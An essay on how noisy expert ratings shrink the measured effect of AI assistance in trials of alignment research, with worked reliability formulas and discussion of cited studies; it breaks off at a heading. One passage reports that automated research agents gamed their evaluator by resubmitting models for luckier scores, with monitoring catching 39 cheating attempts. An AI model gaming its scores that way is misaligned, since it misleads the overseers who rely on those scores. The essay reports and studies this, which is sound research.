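# How unreliable quality ratings shrink the measured effect of AI assistance on research

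## What does it mean for a quality rating to be unreliable?

A quality rating is a number a judge gives a piece of work, such as a grade on an essay or a reviewer's score for a paper. Ratings are unreliable to the extent that they depend on who judged the work and on what day, rather than on the work itself. Psychologists have studied this problem for more than a century, mostly in mental tests. It also affects newer studies in which people do research with or without an AI assistant and experts score the results. When the experts disagree, the assistant's effect looks smaller relative to the spread of scores, and the study is more likely to miss it.

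Suppose a hundred researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, each write a short memo proposing an experiment and explaining what its result would show. Fifty of them, chosen at random, get an AI assistant, and the other fifty work without one. These two groups are the arms of the trial, and each memo is an output. Experts who had no part in the writing then score the memos from 1 to 10. The organizers remove names and file data, shuffle the memos and do not tell the experts which arm each memo came from. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of recommendations for trials that measure how access to AI affects human performance, recommends all of these precautions. Such blinding can still fail. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues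 (2025) hid the source of each text from their raters but found it was often obvious when a language model had written one.

Experts are needed to rate alignment research because much of it can't be checked directly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, from "fuzzy" ones, where reasonable experts may differ on whether an output is good. Someone trying to make a model more capable can train it, run it on a benchmark and see whether the score went up. The equivalent test in alignment would be to deploy the model and see whether it does something harmful, which nobody can safely do with a dangerous model. Researchers therefore study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and have to judge how much the stand-ins show. Much of the field also concerns the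 risks of AI systems that do not exist yet, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) points out that answers about these can only be checked against human judgment.

Some alignment work has an automatic metric. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) had AI systems work on ten known failures and measured the results with public benchmarks and automated auditing tools. But it warns that its findings may not carry over to open-ended research. A memo proposing an experiment is open-ended research with no answer key, so people have to score it in the trial.

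### True score and error

The standard way to think about such scores is classical test theory. In the notation of ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, an observed score X is the sum of a true score and an error:

X = T + E

A memo's true score T is the average score it would get from all the experts who might have scored it. The error E in any one expert's score is that score minus T. If a memo's true score is 6 and an expert gives it a 4, the error is −2.

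"True score" is a slightly misleading name. *Classical Measurement Errors*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, says the term can mean either a property that exists whether or not anyone measures it, like a person's height, or the average of all possible measurements, like a person's average reaction time. Under the second reading, errors average zero and are uncorrelated with true scores by definition, whereas under the first these are assumptions that might be false. The second reading suits the memo trial because there is no direct way to measure a memo's merit.

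Because errors and true scores are uncorrelated, their variances add up. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.) Reliability is the share of the total that comes from true scores. Suppose that among memos of the same arm the true scores have a variance of 0.7, and that the errors of a single expert's scores have a variance of 2.4. Then the observed scores have a variance of 3.1, and the reliability of one expert's score, ρ₁, is

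ρ₁ = 0.7 / (0.7 + 2.4) ≈ 0.23

Less than a quarter of the variation in scores reflects differences between memos. A memo's true score typically differs from the average by about 0.8 points, while the score an expert gives it typically differs from its true score by about 1.5 points. The square root of the reliability is the correlation between observed and true scores, which is about 0.48 here. If the scores follow bell curves and a different expert scores each memo, the better of two randomly chosen memos gets the higher score only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

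*A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) gives a rule of thumb that anything below 0.5 is poor. The numbers here are invented, but they are plausible. Before discussing their scores, the AI safety researchers whom Baig and colleagues recruited agreed on which of two research proposals was better only 53% of the time.

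### Where rater noise comes from

Rater noise is the part of a rating's difference from the true score that is unrelated to the study arm. It has several sources, and averaging or comparing scores affects them differently. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein named these sources in their book *Noise*. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their scheme.

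First, some experts score more harshly than others, which the book calls "level noise." One expert's scores might average 4 and another's 6 on the same memos. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article on radiation oncology, gives the example of a doctor who consistently marks larger areas for treatment than a colleague.

Experts can also differ in which outputs they favor. Suppose one expert doubts that studying a model's internal workings will ever pay off and marks down every memo that relies on it, while another is keen on such work and marks the same memos up. Their average ratings may be identical even though they prefer different memos. The book classifies this as stable "pattern noise". Baig and colleagues found a good deal of it when they analyzed recorded discussions between researchers who had scored the same proposals. The researchers had different expectations about how well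 a technique would generalize, or weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently.

The same expert may also score the same memo differently from day to day, for example when tired or short of time. The book calls this "occasion noise". *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, an article in The Conversation that draws on an interview with Kahneman, mentions one of the book's examples, in which the same fingerprint analyst can judge the same print differently at different times. Some of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues recorded arose because one researcher had misread the proposal. These are probably occasion noise too, since a second reading might well have resolved them.

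The variances of the three sources sum to the total variance. In the memo trial, suppose the total of 2.4 is made up of 0.6 from harshness, 1.2 from taste and 0.6 from day-to-day inconsistency.

None of this is visible in a single score. A 4 could mean that the expert was harsh or that the memo was weak. As ten Hove and colleagues explain, a study needs at least two raters per output to separate differences between raters from differences between outputs, and at least three for an accurate estimate. Even then, if each expert scores each memo only once, the organizers can't separate taste from day-to-day inconsistency. To do that, they would have to ask experts to score some memos again, ideally after the experts have forgotten their first scores.

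### The intraclass correlation

When several raters score the same outputs, researchers usually estimate reliability with an intraclass correlation, or ICC. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) describes it in general terms as the variance of interest divided by the sum of that variance and the unwanted variance. The ICC has several versions because researchers can choose which variance to count as unwanted. Two of those choices matter for the memo trial.

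The appropriate measure of reliability depends partly on whether the study will use a single expert's score or the average of several. Averaging the scores of k independent experts divides the error variance by k, so the average is more reliable than any one score. A single-rater ICC estimates the reliability of one expert's score, ρ₁, and an average-rater ICC estimates the reliability of the whole panel's average, ρₖ. *Better Together*, which examined how consistently assessors apply US intelligence standards when they score reports, gives both figures and notes that the right one depends on how people will use the scores.

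The other choice is between absolute agreement and consistency. Absolute agreement requires two experts to give a memo the same score, while consistency allows one expert's scores to be higher than the other's by a constant amount. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* gives the example of two people who both find face A more attractive than face B, but one of them rates both faces higher, so their ratings are consistent but do not agree. Differences in harshness between experts count as error in an agreement ICC but not in a consistency ICC. With the variances above, and treating the experts as a sample from a larger pool, the four combinations come out as follows.

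| | One expert | Average of three experts |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute agreement | 0.7 / (0.7 + 2.4) ≈ 0.23 | 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 0.47 |
| Consistency | 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.8) ≈ 0.28 | 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.6) ≈ 0.54 |

Two papers could therefore report ICCs of 0.54 and 0.23 for the same experts and the same memos, so readers learn little from an ICC unless they know which version it is. According to Liljequist and colleagues, a consistency ICC larger than the agreement ICC indicates that some raters systematically score higher than others.

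Which row applies to a trial depends on whether the same experts score every memo. If they do, a harsh expert lowers both arms equally, so harshness doesn't affect the comparison. But a hundred memos are a lot of reading, and organizers will often split them up. A memo scored by a harsh expert then loses points that another memo keeps, and harshness becomes a source of error. Ten Hove and colleagues account for this by multiplying the harshness variance by a factor that depends on how much the sets of experts overlap. With three experts per memo, the factor is 0 if the same three score everything and 1/3 if no two memos share an expert. When no experts are shared, the two kinds of ICC are identical, so the agreement row applies. Most real studies probably fall somewhere between these extremes.

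### The same raters on different memos

Reliability depends partly on which outputs the raters score, because true-score variance depends on those outputs and appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula. A scoring rubric with an ICC of 0.8 in one study may therefore be more or less reliable in another.

Even if the experts' error variance stays at 2.4, the reliability of their scores depends on how much the memos differ in quality. If the writers range from first-year students to senior researchers, the true scores might have a variance of 4, which makes the reliability of one expert's score 4 / 6.4, or about 0.63. If the organizers admit only writers who passed a demanding selection, the variance might fall to 0.2 and the reliability to 0.2 / 2.6, or about 0.08. The experts are just as careful in the second case, but the memos are so similar in quality that they are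 harder to tell apart.

Koo and Li warn that a low ICC can reflect little variation among the things rated as well as disagreement among the raters. *Estimation of an inter-rater intra-class correlation coefficient that overcomes common assumption violations* describes the opposite problem, in which pooling data from diverse subjects inflates the ICC above what the instrument will achieve in its intended use. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* reports single-rating ICCs from 0.24 to 0.77 in its test data, depending on the essay topic. Differences in the spread of essay quality may not fully explain that range, because some topics may also be harder to judge than others.

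Koo and Li advise testing reliability on at least 30 heterogeneous samples, which is sensible for studying an instrument in general. But the pilot for the memo trial should use memos that vary about as much as the trial's own, because unusually varied memos would make the ratings look more reliable than they would be in the trial.

For the same reason, the true-score variance of 0.7 above is for memos *within the same arm*. If the assistant raised true scores by two points, pooling the arms would add 1.0 to that variance. The reliability would then appear to be 1.7 / 4.1, or about 0.41, even though the experts were no better at telling one assisted memo from another.

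### Reliability and validity

Reliable scores can still be wrong. Validity is whether scores measure what they are supposed to measure, in this case the merit of the research, and experts can agree closely while all being mistaken. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, despite a lack of evidence for it. A panel of those physicists might have scored memos about the aether very reliably. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* raises a more specific worry for trials of AI assistance, that an assistant can lift scores through superficial fluency or sheer length. If all the experts favor polished prose, the assisted arm gains points, the ICC stays high, and adding more experts with the same preference does not remove the bias. This is condition-linked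 bias, which is rating error that favors one arm, as distinct from rater noise. Reliability still matters for validity, because scores that are mostly noise cannot track merit closely.

### Measuring the difference between the arms

Suppose the assisted memos average 5.9 and the unassisted ones 5.4, a raw difference of 0.5 points. Anyone who knows the scale can interpret that difference directly, but it is hard to compare with a result from a study that scored papers from 1 to 5.

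Researchers therefore often report a standardized effect, which is the raw difference divided by the standard deviation of scores within the arms. Here the raw difference between assisted and unassisted memos is 0.5 points and the standard deviation of observed scores is √3.1, or about 1.76 points, so the observed standardized effect, d, is about 0.28. The true standardized effect, δ, divides by the standard deviation of the true scores. Rater noise widens the spread of observed scores but not of true scores, so d is smaller than δ. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting effects both in original units and in standardized form.

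The last term is power, the probability that a trial will show a statistically significant difference when there is a real difference of a given size. Even if the assistant is useless, chance will produce some difference between two groups of fifty memos. Researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large, conventionally less than 5% of the time. If the assistant really adds half a point and the trial has 80% power to detect that, about 80 out of 100 such trials would show a significant benefit. Power rises with the size of the difference and the number of memos, and it falls as the scores become more spread out, whether the spread comes from the memos or from the people scoring them.

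## How does rater noise shrink the measured effect of AI assistance?

In the memo trial, the half-point gain is 0.28 standard deviations of the observed scores but 0.60 standard deviations of the true scores. The true effect δ is therefore more than twice the observed effect d. The ratio of d to δ depends only on the reliability of the scores.

### The derivation

The raw difference is the difference between the two arms' average observed scores. Each arm's average observed score is its average true score plus its average error. If the organizers assign experts to memos without regard to arm, and blinding works, the expected error is zero in both arms. The expected raw difference is then Δ, the difference between the average true scores. The raw difference in any single trial will be somewhat above or below Δ by chance, but rater noise doesn't bias it in either direction.

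Noise does widen the spread of scores within each arm. If σ_X is the standard deviation of observed scores within an arm and σ_T that of true scores, reliability ρ is σ_T² / σ_X², which rearranges to

σ_X = σ_T / √ρ

The last step is to divide the raw difference by this inflated standard deviation:

d = Δ / σ_X = (Δ / σ_T) × √ρ = δ√ρ

In the memo trial, the formula gives 0.598 × 0.475, or about 0.28. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (Karvelis and Diaconescu, 2025) derives it in the same way for treatment and control groups.

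If the true effect is 0.5, the measured effect d is 0.47 when reliability is 0.9 and 0.27 when reliability is 0.3. Because d scales with the square root of reliability, it halves only when reliability falls to 0.25. If the organizers average several experts' scores for each memo, ρ is the reliability of that average.

Some researchers wrongly believe that none of this applies to comparisons between groups. Karvelis and Diaconescu quote six published papers that suggest this, including one that describes reliability as "not very relevant or informative" for studies comparing conditions or groups. Karvelis and Diaconescu think the mistake comes from confusing comparisons between groups with comparisons of the same people under two conditions. When the same people take a test under both conditions, the test can have low reliability because people hardly differ from one another, and still show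 a very clear effect of condition.

This is partly right even in a trial with two separate arms. The formula gives the change in d with reliability if δ stays the same. But suppose the organizers can choose which writers to recruit, the assistant adds half a point for every kind of writer, and the experts' error variance is always 2.4.

| Writers | True-score variance | Reliability (ρ₁) | δ | d |
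|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students to senior researchers | 4.0 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| The original trial | 0.7 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Carefully selected | 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.12 | 0.31 |

The trial with the least reliable scores has the largest d. Selecting similar writers lowers reliability, but it also removes real variation in memo quality, so the same half-point difference produces a larger d. Low reliability therefore goes with a smaller d when experts disagree more, but not when the memos are more alike.

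### Spearman's 1904 result

Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, worked out the same shrinkage for correlations in 1904. If two things correlate at r_true, and a researcher measures them with reliabilities ρ_x and ρ_y, the observed correlation is

r_observed = r_true × √(ρ_x × ρ_y)

A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, they add nothing to the covariance on average, but they increase both standard deviations. Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives essentially this proof.

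Spearman's formula applies to a trial if one of the two variables is the arm, coded 1 for assisted and 0 for unassisted. The organizers know for certain which arm they assigned each memo to, so that variable has a reliability of 1. Only the reliability of the scores then matters, as *Artifacts and Bias in Effect Sizes*, a chapter of an online statistics guide, points out. The formula becomes r_observed = r_true × √ρ, which has the same form as d = δ√ρ.

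Spearman's formula for correlations, though, uses the reliability ρ in the whole sample, which is slightly higher than the reliability within arms that the formula for d uses. With arms of equal size, a true effect of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of 0.243. If reliability within arms is 0.30, reliability in the whole sample is 0.313, and the observed correlation is 0.136. That converts back to a standardized effect of 0.27, exactly what the formula for d gives.

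A larger trial does not solve the problem. Spearman (1910) recalled having pointed out that the disturbance is "not in the least bettered by making the series longer". With ten thousand memos instead of a hundred, the organizers would get a much more precise estimate of d, but it would be a precise estimate of 0.27 when the true effect is 0.5. (The extra memos do make it easier to detect that there is some effect.)

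### When the raw difference shrinks too

Purely random error does not shrink the raw difference. If the assistant adds half a point to the true scores, the expected difference is half a point whether reliability is 0.9 or 0.1. The raw difference is therefore a fair estimate of how many points the assistant adds, though it still varies by chance. But this depends on errors averaging zero for good and bad memos alike, and in some common situations they don't.

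Raters can shrink the measured difference by hedging. Suppose each expert forms an impression of a memo and then reports a score halfway between that impression and 5.5, the middle of the scale. The arm averages of 5.9 and 5.4 become 5.7 and 5.45, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.5 points to 0.25. The effect on d depends on where the noise comes from. If all the noise is in the impressions, hedging halves it too, and d stays at 0.28. If it all enters afterwards, when experts choose a number, hedging doesn't reduce it, and d falls to about 0.16.

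Hedging can be a sensible way to score. If an expert knows that her impressions are unreliable and can't tell which arm a memo came from, her best guess at its quality is her impression pulled toward the average for all memos. At a reliability of 0.23, she should move her score only about 0.23 points from the average for every point her impression differs from it. If all the experts did this, the half-point effect would shrink to about 0.11 points. The organizers couldn't detect the loss from an ICC, because rescaling everyone's scores in the same way doesn't change the ICC.

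The ends of the scale can also compress scores. Nobody can overrate a memo that deserves a 10 out of 10, so rating errors can only lower its score. If the assistant mostly improves memos that were already good, the scores will show only part of the improvement.

### Pass/fail judgments

This problem is most extreme with pass/fail judgments. Suppose the experts only decide whether each memo deserves funding, and a memo counts as deserving if most of the experts who might have judged it would pass it. The only possible errors are failing a deserving memo and passing an undeserving one, so errors bring the two groups' pass rates closer together.

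Sensitivity is the probability that an expert passes a deserving memo, and specificity is the probability that an expert fails an undeserving one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the consequences for language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect, but the arithmetic is the same for human judges:

observed pass rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true pass rate + (1 − specificity)

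If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both arms, the last term cancels when the organizers subtract one arm's pass rate from the other's. The measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. If 60% of assisted memos and 40% of unassisted ones deserve funding, and sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8, the experts will pass 56% of the assisted memos and 44% of the unassisted ones, so a gap of 20 points becomes 12. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 would also turn 20 points into 12, because the shrinkage depends only on the sum of the two. A judge who passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so the gap disappears.

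A more accurate judge shrinks the measured effect only modestly. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to classify whether pairs of review comments made the same criticism. The model's estimated sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. Those error rates would multiply a true 20-point effect by 0.84, giving a measured effect of about 17 points.

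When the judge's accuracy differs between the things being compared, the observed difference can even have the wrong sign. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but two AI judges put it about 12 points behind. The judges' J was only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. This kind of condition-linked bias could arise in a trial of AI assistance if, for instance, experts found bad reasoning harder to spot in fluent, AI-assisted prose.

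### Head-to-head comparisons

In many evaluations, raters pick the better of two outputs instead of scoring each one. The result is a win rate, the share of pairs in which the assisted output wins. Rater noise also attenuates effects measured this way, even though the win rate isn't calculated using a standard deviation.

Pick one assisted and one unassisted memo at random, and suppose the scores follow bell curves. The difference between the two scores averages Δ and has a standard deviation of √2 × σ_X, because both memos contribute variance. The assisted memo wins if the difference is above zero, which happens with probability

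win rate = Φ(d / √2) = Φ(δ√ρ / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For a true effect of 0.5, the numbers are as follows.

| Reliability | Observed effect (d) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 58% |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 56% |

Noise pulls the win rate toward 50%, since a coin flip is what remains when the scores are pure noise.

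The psychologists McGraw and Wong proposed this kind of probability as an effect size in 1992. A handout titled *CL* repeats their example that a randomly chosen young American man is taller than a randomly chosen young woman 92% of the time. Suppose someone estimates the heights by eye, with errors that have a standard deviation of 4 inches. By the same formula, the man would seem taller only about 79% of the time.

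Having one expert compare both memos directly helps a little, because that expert's harshness affects both memos equally. In the memo trial, the win rate would be 66% with perfect scores, 58% if different experts scored the two memos, and 59% if one expert compared them. Most of the loss comes from experts' taste and day-to-day inconsistency, which a direct comparison doesn't remove.

Fiedler notes that the pass/fail formula also applies to win rates if the judge picks the worse option with some fixed probability. With a judge who is right 80% of the time, a true win rate of 64% would appear as 58%. Assuming a fixed probability is cruder for research memos, since experts are presumably more likely to misjudge a close pair than a lopsided one.

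### When ratings are noisier in one arm

This section has so far assumed that scores are equally reliable in both arms, but they may not be. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make errors that do not resemble human mistakes and that reviewers may struggle to identify. If such errors appear in assisted memos, experts might disagree more when scoring those memos, because some would notice the errors and others would not.

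Unequal noise does not move the raw difference, provided that errors still average zero in each arm. It does change the standard deviation. If true scores vary equally in the two arms, Karvelis and Diaconescu show that

d = δ × √(2ρ₁ρ₂ / (ρ₁ + ρ₂))

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are, in this formula only, the reliabilities in the two arms. The expression under the root is their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower of the two. With reliabilities of 0.2 and 0.5 it is 0.29, and a true effect of 0.5 appears as 0.27. The ordinary average of the two reliabilities is 0.35, which would have suggested 0.30.

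*Classical Measurement Errors* recommends the ordinary average of the two arms' reliabilities, weighted by the size of the arms. This is correct if the *observed* scores vary equally in both arms, while the harmonic mean is correct if the *true* scores do. With arms of equal size, dividing the average true-score variance by the average observed variance works in both cases.

Reliability can also differ between the arms even when the experts are equally careful with both. Suppose the assistant mainly helps weaker writers, so the variance of true scores is 0.3 in the assisted arm and 0.7 in the other. With an error variance of 2.4 in both arms, the reliabilities are 0.11 and 0.23. The average true-score variance is 0.5 and the average observed variance is 2.9, so the combined reliability is 0.17. A half-point gain is then a standardized effect of 0.71 in true scores but 0.29 in observed scores.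 An organizer who saw only the two reliabilities might wrongly conclude that assisted memos are harder for the experts to rate.

### A false gap between safety and capabilities research

To find out whether AI speeds up work on making models safe as much as it speeds up work on making them more capable, researchers would naturally run trials of both and compare the effects. The outcomes have different units, such as benchmark points for one and expert scores for the other, so the comparison has to use standardized effects, which rater noise distorts.

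Suppose an AI assistant helps capabilities and safety research equally, with a true effect of 0.5 on each. In the capabilities trial, people write training code that is scored by running it. This scoring is nearly automatic, so its reliability is 0.9. In the safety trial, people write conceptual arguments and experts rate them, with a reliability of 0.2. The observed effects are 0.47 for capabilities and 0.22 for safety. By the usual rules of thumb, the first is a medium effect and the second a small one, and a reader could conclude that AI is twice as useful for capabilities research.

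Noise can also reverse the order of the two effects. If the true effect were 0.8 for safety research and 0.5 for capabilities research, the observed effects would be 0.36 and 0.47. At these reliabilities, the assistant would have to help safety research more than twice as much as capabilities research, in standardized terms, to look equally useful for both.

These reliabilities are illustrative, but ratings are probably less reliable in alignment than in capabilities research, because fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI agents to take on more of these tasks, and harder ones, as automation proceeds. If so, ratings in trials of the most advanced AI-assisted alignment work will tend to become less reliable over time. The measured benefit of AI assistance could then fall from year to year even if the true benefit stayed the same.

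AI may really be worse at conceptual work than at code, as a measured gap suggests, and raters' bias toward polished prose could make it look better at conceptual work than it is. But readers can't compare two standardized effects without knowing how reliable each outcome was. The same applies within capabilities research to comparisons between tasks that a computer scores and tasks that people judge.

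### Scoring alignment research without raters

Researchers can avoid rater noise by choosing an outcome that doesn't depend on expert opinion. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this for part of alignment research in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), work for an Anthropic fellowship program. They chose failures that benchmarks can already measure, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), so that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" would determine whether a fix worked.

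Their automated researchers were Claude Opus 4.8 agents. Five of them worked in parallel on each of ten failures for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, use it to train a small model for about half an hour, and receive a score from a separate evaluator. The score measured what share of the gap between the untrained model's performance and perfect performance the method closed. The evaluator combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. It also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

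For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented these ideas and scored them in the same way. On all seven, the best automated method closed more of the gap than the best human idea. The share of the gap closed can be interpreted without dividing it by a standard deviation, so disagreement among experts can't shrink it.

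In another comparison, the team gave 30 runs a human idea as a starting point and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. If experts had rated the resulting methods, noise in their ratings could easily have masked a real difference. Because the methods were scored on a benchmark instead, the result is better evidence that the human ideas made little difference, although scores still vary from run to run.

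Benchmark scores are noisy too, and here the noise made the agents look better. The best automated result was the highest of roughly 150 scores, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good, the top score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations of noise above their true quality. Some agents tried to exploit this by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. According to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the paper on the same study, monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those were resubmissions of this kind. Apart from noise, the comparison also favored the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing results and the human researchers could not.

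The study still relied on judgment in some benchmarks, where a language model grades free-form answers, so the pass/fail formula applies to them. Suppose training raises a model's true rate of good answers from 40% to 70%, which closes half of the gap to 100%. With a grader whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8, the measured rate would rise from 44% to 62%, which closes only about a third of the measured gap. The team validated each benchmark before using it, and its graders may well have been more accurate than that.

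The larger problem is what benchmarks leave out. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* acknowledges that the scores are only proxies for how a model behaves in deployment, and that a method may harm abilities nobody measured. A new or rare failure may have no benchmark for the agents to optimize. Other failures might appear only when a model works on its own for days, so half an hour of training and a quick test would not expose them.

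The same limit applies to the study's most ambitious result. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only those ten failures, so the small gap does not mean the two versions were almost equally safe overall.

People had also done much of the work before any scoring began, by deciding which failures mattered and which tests would count as measuring them. According to Bowkis and colleagues, humans would still perform some tasks at an early stage of automation, such as judging how far results generalize beyond the experiment and whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient. An assistant that helped researchers make those judgments better would gain no points on a benchmark. To measure that kind of help, a study still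 needs experts to read and rate the work.

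## How reliable are expert ratings of AI safety research?

Few studies have measured how well experts agree about AI safety research, and their results differ widely. Ten safety researchers who judged short research proposals agreed little more often than chance. A smaller group rated objections to philosophical and strategic arguments, and their scores were more consistent than those of most journal reviewers. Rater noise would remove most of an AI assistant's standardized effect from the measurement in the first case, but little of it in the second.

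### Judging research proposals

Baig and colleagues collected the proposal ratings to build TASTE, a test of whether AI models can tell good safety research proposals from weak ones. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote three proposals of a few hundred words for each of 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety evaluation did not include. The ten researchers had six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them gave each of the 135 proposals an overall score from 1 (typical AI output) to 5 (the standard of a full-time safety researcher). For each question, they also reported whether their confidence was weak, medium or strong.

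The four researchers had 90 minutes to rate the 15 proposals for five questions, or six minutes per proposal. They then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements for an hour before revising its scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. Those two had not taken part in the first researcher's discussion, so a persuasive partner could not have produced the agreement.

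| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues highlight that agreement rose from 53% for all judgments before discussion to 68% for strong-confidence judgments after it. The improvement appeared only among judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about. Across all judgments, agreement fell from 53% to 49% after discussion, and it was just as low in a separate round comparing AI-written proposals with human ones.

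I would be cautious about the 68%.

This result rests on only 58 comparisons, and 30 of those came from a single researcher. That researcher's agreement rate was 62%, barely above the 59% for their judgments before discussion. The 42% rate for medium-confidence judgments, well below the 50% expected from guessing, also shows how much these figures can vary by chance.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Other researchers scored the same proposal higher 77% of the time. Most of these pairs combine proposals for different questions, which often had different raters, so the 77% figure usually comes from comparing one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher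 had scored both proposals.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and identified 129 disagreements. Fable 5, another Anthropic model, summarized the transcripts, drew up the categories and assigned each disagreement a main cause, so the share of disagreements due to each cause is approximate.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize | 23% |
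| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings, confusing text, unclear fit and unfamiliar literature account for 37% of the disagreements. Clearer proposals, more reading time or a short literature summary might prevent many of these disagreements. The top two causes account for 44% and are harder to remove, because both researchers may have understood the proposal.

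In one recorded case, two researchers disagreed about a plan to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) leave detectable traces. One valued it as a simple first step that the field needed, while the other thought it lacked novelty. The first researcher softened a little after they discussed it, but they still disagreed, and reading the plan more carefully would not have settled the disagreement.

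### Converting agreement into reliability

An agreement rate is not a reliability, but one can be converted into the other if scores follow bell curves. Suppose two researchers each score proposals A and B. The gap between the first researcher's two scores is the true gap plus some error. The second researcher's gap contains the same true gap and a different error. The true gap makes up a share ρ of the variance of each, so the two observed gaps have a correlation of ρ, the reliability of a single score. The researchers agree when both gaps have the same sign, which happens with probability

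agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

or, the other way round,

ρ = sin(π × (agreement − 1/2))

with angles in radians. Agreement of 53% implies a reliability of about 0.09, and agreement of 68% implies about 0.54. A true effect of 0.5 would appear as 0.15 at the lower figure and 0.37 at the higher one. Both are consistency figures, since harshness cancels out when one person scores both proposals.

At a reliability of 0.09, one researcher would prefer the proposal with the higher true score about 60% of the time. This is higher than the 53% rate at which two researchers agree, because either researcher's errors can make them disagree.

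These conversions are very rough. The 53% comes from 328 comparisons. If they were all independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 58%, which corresponds to reliabilities from just below zero to about 0.26. The interval for the 68% would run from 56% to 80%, or reliabilities from about 0.2 to 0.8. The true uncertainty is larger because the same researchers and proposals recur across comparisons.

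Leaving out ties probably makes the reliability look higher than it is. Almost three-quarters of the scores were a 2 or a 3, so researchers often gave two proposals the same score, and Baig and colleagues excluded those pairs. The excluded pairs were mostly close calls, and researchers would have disagreed on them more often if forced to choose.

Filtering by confidence creates a different problem, because strongly confident researchers may have been rating easier questions, and the researchers they were compared with could have any level of confidence. If the confident scores were more reliable than the others, 0.54 lies between the two reliabilities. The organizers of a trial also could not simply adopt the higher figure, because only about a fifth of the comparisons after discussion involved a strongly confident judgment, and discarding the rest would lose most of the data.

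The benchmark's 77% is even weaker evidence of how reliable the raters were, because selecting pairs with a large gap raises agreement even if nobody's scores become more reliable. For proposals answering different questions, strong-confidence judgments after discussion matched other researchers' scores 64% of the time, which implies a reliability of about 0.43. At that reliability, and with the spread of scores in the data, a two-point gap in one researcher's scores should predict the preference it is compared with about 76% of the time. The observed figure was 79%, so selecting for large gaps explains most of the increase from 64%.

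### Rating arguments

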